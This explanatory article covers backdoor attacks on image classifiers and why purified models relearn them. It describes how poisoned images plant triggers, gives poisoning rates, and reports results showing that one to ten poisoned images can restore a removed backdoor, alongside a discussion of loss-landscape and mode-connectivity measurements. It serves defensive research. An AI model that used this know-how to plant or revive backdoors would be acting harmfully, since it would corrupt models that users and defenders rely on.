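# Why purified image classifiers relearn their backdoors: loss landscapes, mode connectivity and the defenses built on them

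## Backdoors, purification and paths between networks

A backdoor in an image classifier is a hidden behavior that an attacker trains into it. The classifier performs about as well as any other on normal images, but when an image contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, the classifier returns a label the attacker chose, whatever the image shows. The trigger can be a small patch in one corner or faint noise over the whole image.

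Someone who suspects that a model has a backdoor can try to remove it by changing the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine every prediction. This is called purification, and it usually needs only a little clean data. It works by the standard test, which is whether the trigger stops having an effect. But a few poisoned images are often enough to bring the backdoor back, much faster than a never-poisoned model would learn it. One explanation is that purification moves the weights only a short distance, to a point from which further training can easily restore the old behavior.

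### How poisoned images plant a backdoor

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes the basic attack and the situation that makes it plausible. Training a large network is expensive, so many users pay someone else to do it or download a finished model. A careful user holds back some test images and accepts the model only if it classifies enough of them correctly, so the attacker has to preserve accuracy on ordinary images. The user also chose the architecture, so the attacker can't add a separate trigger detector and has to use the same set of weights to detect the trigger and classify images.

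Ordinary training on poisoned data teaches one network both to classify clean images correctly and to give images with the trigger the attacker's label. The attacker copies a fraction of the training images, stamps the trigger on the copies, gives them the desired false label and trains on the mixture. The stamped images vary in content and share only the stamp and the label, so the easiest way for training to lower the error on them is to make the network respond to the stamp.

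Gu and colleagues first tried this on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, using a single bright pixel in the corner as the trigger. They tested all 90 pairings of a true digit with a false label. Error on clean digits was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than in a network without the backdoor, so a user who tests only on clean images will find nothing wrong. At most 0.09% of triggered digits escaped the attacker's label. In a traffic-sign version of the attack, the network classified more than 90% of triggered stop signs as speed-limit signs. The team also stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office, and the network labeled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

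The digit network had developed filters in its first layer that responded to the trigger. The traffic-sign network had no such filters, but three groups of neurons in its last convolutional layer (one of the layers that extract visual features) fired only when the trigger was present. So the backdoor in these networks had an identifiable location, and a repair could either destroy it or only disconnect it.

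Later attacks vary the trigger and the labels. Four of them recur in research on purification, and *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (Min, Qin and colleagues, 2024) uses all four. Its experiments are mainly on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten categories.

The *BadNets* attack stamps a patch on an image. Min and colleagues use a 3-by-3 checkerboard in the lower right corner, which covers nine of the image's 1,024 pixels.

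*Blended* mixes a pattern into the whole image. Min and colleagues use random noise at a blend ratio of 0.1 during training and 0.2 at test time, so the attacker can keep the training images inconspicuous and still apply a stronger trigger. Chen, Liu and colleagues introduced the attack in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017). With 115 poisoned images, they made it succeed more than 97% of the time and kept test accuracy close to that of a clean model.

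*SSBA*, the sample-specific backdoor attack, gives each image its own nearly invisible pattern, so a defender has no fixed patch or overlay to look for.

In the other three attacks, someone looking through the training data could notice a frog labeled "airplane". The label-consistent attack (*LC*) avoids this risk by adding the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class, so every poisoned image keeps its correct label. The network learns to associate the trigger with airplanes, and at test time it also classifies frogs and trucks with the trigger as airplanes.

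The poisoning rate is the share of training images that the attacker altered. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images that the model classifies correctly. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test images that the model assigns the attacker's label. It excludes images whose true class is the target, because otherwise even a perfect CIFAR-10 classifier without a backdoor would score about 10%. Min and colleagues' never-poisoned model has an ASR below 1% on each of the four triggers and a clean accuracy of 95.07%. This model is a useful baseline for the backdoored models below, which are all ResNet-18 networks (a standard convolutional design with 18 layers).

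| Attack | 1% poisoned: ASR / clean accuracy | 5% poisoned: ASR / clean accuracy | 10% poisoned: ASR / clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100.0 / 94.77 | 99.99 / 94.04 | 100.0 / 93.73 |
| Blended | 99.12 / 94.90 | 100.0 / 94.77 | 100.0 / 94.28 |
| SSBA | 79.98 / 94.94 | 96.38 / 94.60 | 98.71 / 94.31 |
| LC | not tested | 99.99 / 94.86 | 100.0 / 85.80 |

All values are percentages. In most cells, the attacker gains near-total control while clean accuracy falls by about a point or less. The exception is LC at 10%, where clean accuracy falls by nine points. This is likely because each CIFAR-10 class makes up exactly a tenth of the training images, so a 10% rate puts the trigger on every airplane in the set, leaving the network no unmarked airplanes to learn from. Losing most of one class out of ten would lower accuracy by about that much. LC also needs a large target class, and Min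 and colleagues dropped it on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, which have 100 and 200 classes, because it did not implant reliably.

### Taking the backdoor out

A defender can try to filter poisoned images out before training, or to catch triggered images when the model is in use. Purification takes place after training and before use, when the defender has a finished model and a small set of clean images but does not know the trigger. W0 denotes the weights of the backdoored model and W1 those of the purified model. Purification methods fall into four families.

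- *Fine-tuning* continues training on the clean images. Plain fine-tuning is often too weak, so researchers add something to it: FT-SAM looks for weights whose error stays low when the weights change slightly, and FST (feature shift tuning) tries to shift the network's internal features away from the ones that the backdoor uses.
- *Pruning* switches off the neurons that seem to carry the backdoor. ANP (adversarial neuron pruning) picks them by how badly the network misbehaves when small disturbances hit their weights.
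- *Trigger inversion* reconstructs an approximate trigger from the backdoored model itself, then trains the model to give the right labels on images that carry the reconstruction. BTI-DBF does this by first separating out the features that clean images need.
- *Adversarial unlearning* skips the attempt to recover the real trigger. I-BAU, its best-known example, searches for image changes that fool the current model, trains the model to resist them, and repeats.

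All five methods pass the usual test. Min and colleagues ran them against the four attacks on CIFAR-10 at a 5% poisoning rate. Purification reduced the ASR from between 96% and 100% to at most 5.77% across all twenty combinations, and clean accuracy never dropped below 92.2%. FST's models had an ASR under 1% for every attack, similar to that of the model trained without poisoned images.

A low ASR does not prove that the backdoor is gone, because ASR only measures what a model does with one set of inputs at its current weights. A network would score low if it had lost its trigger detector, but also if it still had the detector and no longer passed the detector's signal on to the output. The difference matters to anyone who plans to train the model further.

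Gu and colleagues found a hint of the second possibility in 2017. They took a backdoored classifier of American traffic signs and adapted it to Swedish ones as a normal user might, keeping the convolutional layers and retraining the final layers from scratch on clean Swedish images. The new model's accuracy was 74.9% on clean signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger, while a counterpart trained without the backdoor fell only from 72.7% to 70.2%. The neurons that had fired for the trigger in the American network still fired for it in the Swedish one. When the researchers multiplied the weights feeding those neurons by ten before adapting the network, accuracy on triggered Swedish signs fell to 49.7%, while accuracy on clean ones dropped by less than four points.

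This experiment is weak evidence about purification, though, because the user froze the layers that held the detector, so we would expect it to survive. A method that adjusts every layer might work better, but to find out, we need a way to describe where the weights end up.

### The line between two networks

Once the architecture is fixed, a network is defined by its weights. A ResNet-20, a small relative of the ResNet-18, has about 274,000 weights, so every possible ResNet-20 is a point in a space of 274,000 dimensions. For a given set of test images, each point also has a height, which is the network's error on those images (or its loss, the smoother quantity that training minimizes). Researchers call the surface formed by these heights the loss landscape.

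Two points determine a straight line. The networks on the line from W0 to W1 have the weights

(1 − t)W0 + tW1, for t from 0 to 1.

At t = 0 this is the backdoored model, at t = 1 it is the purified one, and at t = 0.5 every weight is the average of the two. Each value of t gives a network that one can run on test images, but not necessarily a good one. The average of two good sets of weights can be useless.

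Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, measured when this happens. They trained two copies of one randomly initialized network on the same images, but in different random orders and with different random distortions. The trained copies were about equally accurate, yet for every network larger than a small digit classifier, error on the straight line between the copies' weights rose to the level of random guessing. They then repeated the experiment, but trained the network for a while before copying it. For a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, training for 2,000 of the 63,000 steps (3%) before copying was enough to keep error nearly constant along the line between the two final networks. For a ResNet-50 on the much larger ImageNet, it took 20% of training. Copies made later had less time to drift apart, which might have explained the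 effect by itself, so on CIFAR-10 the researchers also gave them a full-length training run after the split, and the results did not change.

To put a number on the rise, Frankle and colleagues define the error barrier as the highest error on the line minus the mean of the two endpoint errors:

barrier = max over t of E((1 − t)W0 + tW1) − ½ [E(W0) + E(W1)]

where E(W) is the error of the network with weights W. Suppose that W0 misclassifies 5% of clean images, W1 misclassifies 6%, and the worst network on the line misclassifies 6.5%. The mean of the endpoints is 5.5%, so the barrier is 1 percentage point. In practice Frankle and colleagues evaluate 30 evenly spaced networks on the line and treat a barrier under 2 points as none at all, a margin that allows for noise. Two networks with no barrier on the straight line between them are *linearly mode connected*. (Networks that fail this test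 can usually still be joined by a curved path of low error, and reordering the neurons within their layers sometimes removes the barrier on the straight line; several defenses exploit these facts.)

Under this formula, the barrier can never be smaller than half the gap between the endpoint errors, because the worse endpoint is itself on the line. This limit matters for backdoors. In the example just given, the gap accounts for half a point of the 1-point barrier. *Model Merging* (2026), a survey of methods for combining networks, explains a zero barrier as a line along which the loss never rises above the average endpoint loss, which is possible only if the two endpoints have equal loss.

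This hardly matters for clean accuracy, which is nearly equal at W0 and W1, but it matters a great deal for triggered images. The natural measure there is the backdoor error, 1 minus the ASR, which is high when the trigger fails. For the *BadNets* attack and FST, Min and colleagues' figures give a backdoor error of 0.01% at W0 and 99.22% at W1. By Frankle and colleagues' formula, the barrier between them must be at least 49.6 points, even if the error rises linearly from W0 to W1.

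Entezari and colleagues proposed a definition that avoids this, and *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) builds on it. At each point on the line, this definition subtracts a weighted average of the two endpoint losses from the loss at that point. The average moves from the first endpoint's loss to the second's as t goes from 0 to 1, so a steady slope has a barrier of zero and only a rise above the slope counts. The two definitions agree when the endpoints are equal. When the endpoints are as far apart as 0% and 99%, readers need to know which definition is in use, and they will often learn more from the shape of the curve than from either number.

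Any barrier along the line also depends on the images used to test the networks on it. Min and colleagues plotted the error on both clean and triggered images for their purified models. On clean test images, the error stays almost level from the backdoored model to the purified one, whichever purification method they used. On triggered images, the error changes steeply along the same lines, because the trigger works on the backdoored model and fails on the purified one.

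A *basin* here is a region of weight space whose models can be joined by straight lines without a barrier on a stated dataset. Min and colleagues write that backdoored and purified models sit in separate basins, which is true on triggered images, but the same pairs share a basin on clean images. Juneja and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which any weighted average of any number of models in the region must have a loss no higher than the same average of their losses, within a small tolerance. Checking pairs is not enough to establish this, because three models can be connected pairwise without barriers and still have higher loss in the middle of the triangle they form.

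### Why fine-tuned copies stay in the neighborhood

Most purification methods begin at W0 and adjust it, so general findings about fine-tuning bear on where they end up. The main result comes from Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang's *What Is Being Transferred in Transfer Learning?* (2020), which studied networks trained on one task and then another. Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights stayed in one basin, lay close together in weight space and had similar internal features. According to Juneja and colleagues' account of the work, models trained from scratch had barriers between them even when they started from the same random weights.

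The delayed-copy experiment of Frankle and colleagues supports the same conclusion. If the first 3% of training determines which low-error region a CIFAR-10 network will end up in, a fully trained backdoored model is long past that stage. Purification differs from continued training because it uses less data and often a different objective, so it could in principle move the weights out of that region. But fitting the clean images doesn't require leaving the region, and purification has to preserve clean accuracy.

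Fine-tuning may not remove a backdoor permanently. Gu and colleagues found neurons that fire only when the trigger is present. Training changes a weight in proportion to the signal that passes through it, and these neurons are silent on clean images. Plain fine-tuning on clean images therefore gives almost no reason to change the connections leading out of them, and can leave the trigger detector more or less intact. Stronger methods train against the backdoor using reconstructed triggers or artificial attacks, and their low ASR shows that this has some effect. But they still start at W0, and their search can end as soon as the trigger stops working. If W1 is then still close to W0 and in the same clean basin, the two are connected by a path along which every network classifies clean images well. A few triggered images in a later training set may be enough to move the network back along that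 path.

In *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025) give an example in which a short round of fine-tuning did little to remove a backdoor. They took a CIFAR-10 classifier with an SSBA backdoor at 5% poisoning, fine-tuned a copy of it slightly, and used clean images to train a curved path between the two models. An earlier defense had relied on the backdoor fading somewhere along such a path. Here, the loss on poisoned images, measured against the attacker's label, stayed low along the curve, so the trigger still worked. Peng and colleagues attribute this to the two models sharing a basin. This is one example with one attack and deliberately light fine-tuning, so it is weak evidence of what a strong purification method would achieve from the same starting model.

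Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model do not always share a basin. Juneja and colleagues found exceptions in text classification. They compared classifiers fine-tuned from the same pretrained language model, BERT, that differed only in the order of the training data and the random starting values of the final layer. On three tasks, the models fell into distinct clusters. Straight lines between models crossed barriers only when the models belonged to different clusters, even though the models performed similarly on the standard test sets.

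The clusters also corresponded to different ways of solving the task. When the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, models in one cluster relied on word overlap, so they would treat "the dog scared the cat" as support for "the cat scared the dog". Models in the other cluster relied on sentence structure. Ordinary test sentences rarely expose this difference, so the researchers needed a specially built set of sentence pairs to see it. Yet there was a barrier between the two clusters even in the loss on ordinary test sentences. As fine-tuning continued, models deep inside a cluster stayed there, and their membership became firmer.

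A trigger is likewise an unusual input that reveals a difference ordinary tests miss. If image classifiers followed the same pattern, a model that had truly lost its backdoor should be separated from the backdoored model by a barrier on clean images, and Min and colleagues found almost none. This is at best weak evidence that the backdoor remains, because the clusters found by Juneja and colleagues come from text models that differ broadly in how they handle language, while a backdoor may affect only a small part of an image network. A method could then remove the backdoor completely without leaving the clean basin.

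## Testing whether a purified model still holds the backdoor

Researchers can't tell from the position of the weights whether a backdoor is gone, so they need to test the model itself. The test has to distinguish models that have lost the backdoor from models that only suppress it. It also has to account for the fact that a model may have lost the backdoor but relearn it quickly just because the trigger is easy to learn. A checkerboard that always appears in the same corner, for example, is among the easiest patterns for an image classifier to learn.

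Suppose a purified model regains its backdoor after brief training on five poisoned images. Purification may have only suppressed the backdoor, or the trigger may be easy for any network to learn. To distinguish these explanations, researchers need to train a never-backdoored network on the same five images. If that network learns the trigger just as fast, the images account for the result. If its ASR barely rises, something in the purified weights must have helped the purified model relearn the backdoor.

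This comparison makes superficial purification measurable. Let R(W) be the ASR of a model with weights W after a fixed round of retraining that includes a few poisoned images. Purification is superficial if W1 has about the same ASR as the never-poisoned model W_clean before retraining, but R(W1) is much higher than R(W_clean). The difference R(W1) − R(W_clean) measures W1's head start for that round of retraining.

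A never-poisoned model is also the yardstick in a formal definition of complete unlearning by Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*. They require the purified network to give the same outputs as a network trained only on clean data:

f_purified(x) = f_clean(x), for all clean images and all triggered images x.

This definition is stricter than requiring a low ASR. If a purified model classifies a triggered frog as a truck, and truck isn't the attacker's target label, the error doesn't count toward the ASR. The model still fails the definition if the clean model recognizes the frog. However, the definition covers only outputs at the current weights, so a network with an intact but disconnected trigger detector could satisfy it. The definition also can't be applied literally, because even two clean networks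 that differ only in their random starting weights disagree on some images.

### The retuning test

Min and colleagues measured R directly by training each purified CIFAR-10 model for five more epochs (passes through the data) on 1,000 images. Nearly all were clean images from the original training set, included to preserve accuracy. The rest were poisoned: five for BadNets, one for Blended, ten for SSBA and two for LC. The original attack used 2,500 poisoned images, a 5% poisoning rate. The researchers also retrained two other models in the same way, one that had never been poisoned and one that had undergone exact purification, which means fine-tuning on images that carry the real trigger and their correct labels. They averaged all results over three random seeds.

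The table gives the ASR (in percent) before and after retuning for ResNet-18 at a 5% poisoning rate. The last column is the average over the four attacks.

| Model | BadNets | Blended | SSBA | LC | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never poisoned | 0.57 → 0.20 | 0.90 → 8.12 | 0.61 → 1.26 | 0.81 → 1.33 | 0.7 → 2.7 |
| Exact purification | 0.94 → 1.08 | 3.37 → 4.93 | 0.53 → 2.47 | 0.52 → 0.41 | 1.3 → 2.2 |
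| ANP | 4.24 → 100 | 0.30 → 54.93 | 0.44 → 82.74 | 0.92 → 97.92 | 1.5 → 83.9 |
| I-BAU | 1.61 → 100 | 5.77 → 100 | 1.63 → 93.99 | 2.49 → 99.29 | 2.9 → 98.3 |
| FT-SAM | 2.14 → 100 | 2.01 → 78.93 | 4.80 → 72.20 | 3.14 → 97.91 | 3.0 → 87.3 |
| FST | 0.78 → 100 | 0.81 → 99.87 | 0.63 → 85.53 | 0.41 → 90.36 | 0.7 → 93.9 |
| BTI-DBF | 1.08 → 100 | 0.00 → 99.80 | 2.46 → 68.57 | 2.64 → 99.97 | 1.5 → 92.1 |

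FST's models and the never-poisoned model both started with a mean ASR of 0.7%, but after retuning they were 91 points apart. In the most extreme case, I-BAU against *Blended*, a single poisoned image, shown to the model five times, raised the ASR from 5.77% to 100%. The same image raised the never-poisoned model's ASR to 8.12%. Clean accuracy never fell by more than 1.5 points during retuning, so a user who checked only clean accuracy would not have noticed the backdoor's return.

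The 8.12% is the largest value in the clean model's row, and it may partly be noise. In a separate set of experiments at a 1% poisoning rate, Min and colleagues again retuned a clean model with identical starting scores, and it reached 2.77% on *Blended* and 1.50% on *BadNets*. The poisoning rate can't affect a model that never saw poisoned data, so we should expect differences of a few points between runs. This variation makes the difference between the clean model and exact purification meaningless, though it is too small to matter for a gap of 80 or 90 points.

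The pattern is similar for other networks and datasets, although the size of the gap varies. The next table gives the ASR after retuning in each setting, again averaged over the attacks.

| Setting | Never poisoned | Exact purification | ANP | I-BAU | FT-SAM | FST | BTI-DBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, 10% poisoned | 2.7 | 3.0 | 90.1 | 99.2 | 78.2 | 91.9 | 92.3 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50, 5% poisoned | 3.8 | 3.2 | 83.8 | 58.3 | 57.3 | 80.4 | 89.6 |
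| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-161, 5% poisoned | 3.1 | 2.2 | 70.8 | 85.8 | 56.6 | 81.1 | 68.1 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18, 5% poisoned | 0.9 | 0.5 | not reported | not reported | 90.5 | 84.5 | 58.6 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-18, 5% poisoned | 1.4 | 0.9 | not reported | not reported | 87.3 | 77.1 | 61.2 |

ANP did not remove the *BadNets* backdoor from DenseNet-161, so ANP's mean for that model covers three attacks. The CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet rows also cover three attacks, because they leave out LC.

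These averages don't show the few combinations in which an ordinary defense resisted retuning. But every average is far above both controls. Of the defenses Min and colleagues tested, only their own, path-aware minimization, came close to the controls.

For the two larger datasets, the researchers used 25 poisoned images for BadNets, 10 for Blended and 35 for SSBA. They also cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, to a tenth of its CIFAR-10 value and started from networks pretrained on ImageNet. Because the setup differed from the one for CIFAR-10, the useful comparison is with the clean model in the same row, which got the same treatment. BTI-DBF's 58.6% on CIFAR-100, against 92.1% on CIFAR-10, doesn't show that the method works better on CIFAR-100.

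### What exact purification can tell us

Exact purification is useless as a defense because it requires knowing the trigger, but it is a valuable control. Min and colleagues stamped the real trigger on 10% of the clean images available for purification, left the labels correct and fine-tuned the backdoored model for 20 epochs. The purified model was about as hard to retune as one that had never been backdoored, so starting from backdoored weights does not make fast relearning unavoidable.

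BTI-DBF works similarly, but trains on a reconstructed trigger instead of the real one. Its mean ASR was 1.5% before retuning and 92.1% after, compared with 1.3% and 2.2% for exact purification. Min and colleagues conclude that current methods for reconstructing triggers don't recover all the features of the backdoor, and they link the difference in results to how far each method moves the model along the line away from W0. Training on a rough copy of the trigger seems to be enough to suppress the backdoor, but not to prevent the network from relearning it during retuning.

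Exact purification may suppress the backdoor without removing it. During those 20 epochs, the network is trained on many images containing the trigger and penalized whenever it outputs the attacker's label. This could remove the trigger detector, or it could leave the detector in place and train the rest of the network to ignore it so strongly that a few poisoned images can't undo the training. The retuning test gives the same low score in both cases. So although a high score is good evidence that part of the backdoor remains, a low score is much weaker evidence that it has been removed.

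Even exact purification can leave a model with a high ASR after retuning. Zhu and colleagues, who call the method "idealized backdoor unlearning", tested it against ten attacks on CIFAR-10. The ASR after retuning was at most 2.6% for eight of the attacks, but it was 26.1% for ISSBA (another name for the sample-specific attack SSBA) and 70.8% for Refool, which uses reflections as its trigger.

The Refool result could mean that fine-tuning with the real trigger left much of the backdoor intact, or that any network learns Refool's reflections from a couple of examples. Only a clean model's score could show which explanation is right. The paper states that clean models strongly resist the test, but its table of results has no row for a clean model.

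The ISSBA result is also hard to reconcile with Min and colleagues' work. They retuned with twice as many poisoned images, for the same attack and the same 10% poisoning rate, yet exact purification held the ASR to 3.7%. The size of the retuning set may explain the difference. Min and colleagues used 2% of the training data, or 1,000 images, while Zhu and colleagues say they added clean images amounting to 0.02%, which would be ten. The 0.02% may be a misprint, since they also say they followed the original procedure. If it isn't, five poisoned images would make up a third of their retuning set instead of half a percent, and the two papers' scores would come from very different tests.

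### The choice of dose

Min and colleagues used few poisoned images because larger numbers would make the test unreliable. They report that ten *BadNets* images, twice the number they used, would already raise a clean model's ASR significantly. Keeping the number small is sensible, since the test can't distinguish the two models if both learn the backdoor. But it also means that the researchers picked a number at which the clean model's ASR stays low, and reported results only for that number.

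A full dose-response plot would show ASR after retuning against the number of poisoned images, with one curve for the purified model and one for the clean model. For *BadNets*, we know little more than one point on each curve. With five poisoned images, the ASR is 100% for the models purified by each of the five ordinary defenses and 0.20% for the clean model. With ten, the clean model's ASR is higher by an unstated amount.

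The experiment shows that the purified model has a head start on *BadNets*, but not how large it is, because many pairs of curves would fit these facts. The purified model might need four poisoned images to regain its backdoor while a clean model needs eight to acquire one, which would leave the attacker with a twofold advantage. Or the purified model might need only one image and the clean model twelve. Both cases would produce the same entries in the table, but the first would be a modest leftover and the second a nearly intact backdoor.

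The *BadNets* column also doesn't show which defenses work better, because all five scores are at the 100% maximum. Tests with one, two and three poisoned images might separate them, possibly in a different order from their means. In the other columns, where some scores are below 100%, the number of poisoned images is low enough to show differences, such as the 45 points between ANP and FST on *Blended*.

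Two further controls would make the conclusion firmer. The first is to retune the purified model on clean images alone. If the ASR rises even then, the purification was too fragile to survive ordinary training, which is a different problem from fast relearning and a more serious one for a user who has no poisoned data. The second is to apply the same purification method to a never-poisoned model and then retune it. Pruning neurons or resetting layers might make any network learn new patterns faster, and in a comparison with an untouched clean model, that faster learning would be mistaken for a remnant of the backdoor. Exact purification controls for this only when the method being tested is a similar kind of fine-tuning.

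### Evidence that doesn't depend on retraining

Retuning changes the weights, so it could partly create the backdoor it is meant to detect. Min and colleagues also report that altered inputs can make purified models predict the attacker's label again without any change to the weights. These inputs raised the ASR by 66 points on average and had little effect on clean models.

A clean control is even more important here, because small changes to an input can fool even a classifier that was never poisoned. In *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024) tested their own altered inputs on purified and never-poisoned models in four combinations of network and dataset. When the attacker had full access to the model, these inputs succeeded 79.3% of the time on purified models and 61.7% on never-poisoned ones. On CIFAR-10 with a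 ResNet-18, the figures were 93.9% and 85.0%. Most of that success did not require a backdoor, and only the remaining 9 to 18 percentage points could be a sign of one.

The same paper introduces a way to look for the backdoor inside the network, the *backdoor existence coefficient*. The calculation starts with the backdoored model. In each layer, the researchers pick out the neurons that are most closely tied to the trigger, using a measure of how much the trigger changes their activity. They then feed triggered images to the backdoored, purified and clean models and record how those same neurons respond in each. To compare two models, they use centered kernel alignment, a similarity score that equals 1 when a set of responses is compared with itself. Let S_purified be the similarity between the purified and backdoored models in one layer, and S_clean the similarity between the clean and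 backdoored models. The layer's score is

(S_purified − S_clean) / (1 − S_clean),

and the coefficient is the average over all layers. A clean model scores 0 and the backdoored model scores 1. If the clean model's similarity to the backdoored one is 0.4 in some layer and the purified model's is 0.7, the purified model scores 0.3/0.6, or 0.5. The subtraction matters because any two networks that classify the same images will respond alike to some extent.

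Purified models with an ASR near zero often had a high coefficient. FST's was notably high, and the researchers suggest this is because FST resets the network's final layer, which cuts the connection between the backdoor's neurons and the output but leaves the neurons largely unchanged. If they are right, FST only suppresses the backdoor, which would explain why its models relearn it so easily. But in Min and colleagues' experiments, models purified with I-BAU and FT-SAM regained the backdoor about as readily as FST's did, even though their coefficients were fairly low.

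The 2026 paper by Zhu and colleagues (a different Zhu) allows a closer comparison because it reports both the coefficient and the retuning test. For *BadNets*, the two measures gave opposite results. ANP's model had a high coefficient of 0.62 but reached an ASR of only 3.6% after retuning, whereas Min and colleagues had found 100%. The model purified with SAU, a form of adversarial unlearning, had a coefficient of 0.17 but reached 96.9%, and BTI-DBF's model had a coefficient of 0.16 but reached 88.6%.

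The researchers passed these coefficients through a sigmoid, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, because the original values can be negative. A standard sigmoid would put a clean model at 0.5 and a backdoored one at 0.73, but the published scores run from 0.01 to 0.85, so the researchers must also have scaled the values. The scores can probably still be used to rank methods within the paper, but they no longer show how close a model is to being clean. Accuracy and ASR for the same method also vary somewhat between the paper's tables, so the two measures may not come from the same trained models.

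Even so, there is a plausible reason for the two measures to disagree. The coefficient measures resemblance to the backdoored model, which need not determine how quickly a network relearns the attack. Pruning leaves most of a network untouched, so the surviving neurons can respond much as they did in the backdoored model even if the few that mattered for the attack are gone. Adversarial unlearning adjusts weights throughout the network, which can change many neurons' responses, and so lower the coefficient, without destroying whatever allows a few poisoned images to restore the attack.

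## What lies on the line between the backdoored and the purified model

Exact purification and the ordinary methods all bring the ASR close to zero, but only the ordinary methods leave models that relearn the backdoor from a few poisoned images. To find out why, Min and colleagues tested the networks on the straight line between W0 and W1. They call this line the *backdoor-connected path* when the test images are triggered and the *clean-connected path* when they are clean.

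A network purified only by pruning is the backdoored network with some neurons' weights set to zero. On the line between the two models, those weights are 1 − t times their original values, so they are at a tenth of their original strength when t = 0.9 and at half when t = 0.5. The test consists of gradually restoring the pruned neurons' weights and noting when the trigger starts to work. Fine-tuning changes weights throughout the network, but the test still measures how much of the purification has to be undone before the backdoor returns.

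### Clean and triggered images

The error on clean images barely changes along any of these lines, at least for the ResNet-18 that Min and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 with 5% poisoning.

We should expect low loss along the straight line between the backdoored and the purified model, whether or not the backdoor is gone. According to *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026), such lines are common between models that share even an early part of their training. A purified model shares all of the backdoored model's training.

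Moving from the purified model (t = 1) towards the backdoored one (t = 0) increases the backdoored model's share of each weight. For the ordinary methods, the ASR on triggered images tends to climb past 20% once that share exceeds half (t < 0.5). For exact purification, the ASR is still at most 2% at that point, and it stays low until the share exceeds about 80% (t < 0.2).

The two thresholds mark different events. At an ASR of 20%, the backdoor is only beginning to return, and four out of five triggered images may still not receive the attacker's label. The ordinary methods could reach the midpoint of the return well below 0.5, which would put them closer to exact purification than the two numbers suggest. The curves are also averages over several attacks. With four attacks, an average of 25% could mean that every backdoor is a quarter of the way back, or that one has returned completely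 and the other three not at all. Min and colleagues therefore also plot the attacks separately, and they repeat the triggered test at 1% and 10% poisoning, on two other architectures, and on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet.

The backdoor's late return resembles a pattern seen in ordinary training. According to *Plateau in Monotonic Linear Interpolation* (2022), earlier experiments on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet found that on lines from an untrained network to the trained one, the error stays high for most of the way and drops only near the trained end. For the attacker's task, W0 is the trained network. If exact purification leaves little of that task behind, the backdoor's curve should look roughly the same, with the trigger failing until the mixture is nearly all W0. The comparison is loose, because an exactly purified model still has working features for ordinary images and an untrained network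 has none. But it suggests that the early return under the ordinary methods needs explaining, rather than the late return under exact purification.

Min and colleagues also drew lines between the exactly purified model and the models that the other defenses produced. The backdoor error was high along all of them, so averaging two purified models didn't revive the backdoor. Averaging could have revived it if, for example, the trigger's signal had to pass through two connections in a row, each of strength 1, and one defense cut the first connection while the other cut the second. Each purified model would block the signal completely, but in their average both connections would have strength 0.5, and a quarter of the signal (0.5 × 0.5) would get through.

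### From the curves to fast relearning

Min and colleagues use these curves to explain the retuning results. Their argument has four steps:

1. Ordinary purification produces a model W1 with a low ASR.
2. On the line from W1 back to W0, the ASR returns early for ordinary purification and late for exact purification.
3. Ordinary purification therefore stops too soon, before it has moved the model far enough from W0 along this line.
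4. Because the model is still near W0, a few poisoned images can take it back, which is why it relearns the backdoor so fast.

The first two steps are measurements, and the second is reasonably well supported, subject to the caveats about thresholds and averages. The third uses a position on the line to infer how far the weights have moved, which would require knowing the length of each line.

The fourth adds a claim about cause. Retuning follows the gradient of the loss on its own small dataset, so it need not go back along the straight line. Exact purification is also the only method that trains on the real trigger, and that training might produce both the late return and the resistance to retuning, without one causing the other.

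BTI-DBF would be a useful test, because it imitates exact purification with a reconstructed trigger and yet relearns the backdoor almost completely. If its curve resembled that of exact purification, the fourth step would be doubtful. Min and colleagues report notable discrepancies between the two methods on the backdoor path, which fits their argument, but a little later they write that BTI-DBF has a path curve similar to that of exact purification. The second remark refers to the plot of lines that end at the exactly purified model, where every curve is high and flat, so the similarity there means little. Numerical values for the curves from W0 would have shown whether the two methods differ.

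### Why the height of the barrier is uninformative

Min and colleagues write that all purified models have significant error barriers on the way to the backdoored model. The numbers are also consistent with a path that has no hump, although the word "barrier" suggests one.

Frankle and colleagues' formula gives a large value whenever the endpoint errors are far apart, even if there is no hump between them. If the error rises steadily from 0% to 98%, the formula gives 98 − 49 = 49 points. *BUMP* (2026) restricts the formula to models with approximately equal losses, which excludes comparing a backdoored model with a purified one on triggered images.

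The table compares four curves under that formula and under the alternative that subtracts a sloping line between the endpoints.

| Backdoor error between the two endpoints | Barrier above the endpoints' mean | Barrier above the sloping line |
|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily from 0% to 98% | 49 | 0 |
| Jumps from 0% to 98% at t = 0.83 | 49 | 16 |
| Jumps from 0% to 98% at t = 0.17 | 49 | 82 |
| Starts and ends at 0%, with a peak of 49% halfway | 49 | 49 |

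The first formula gives 49 points for all four curves, although only the last has a hump. The second formula separates them, but for the two jumps its value is 98 × (1 − t), which depends only on the jump's position t. *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025) describes networks on the line with lower loss than either end, so it measures some barriers from the low points of the curve. Readers can't compare barrier heights across papers unless they know how each paper measured them.

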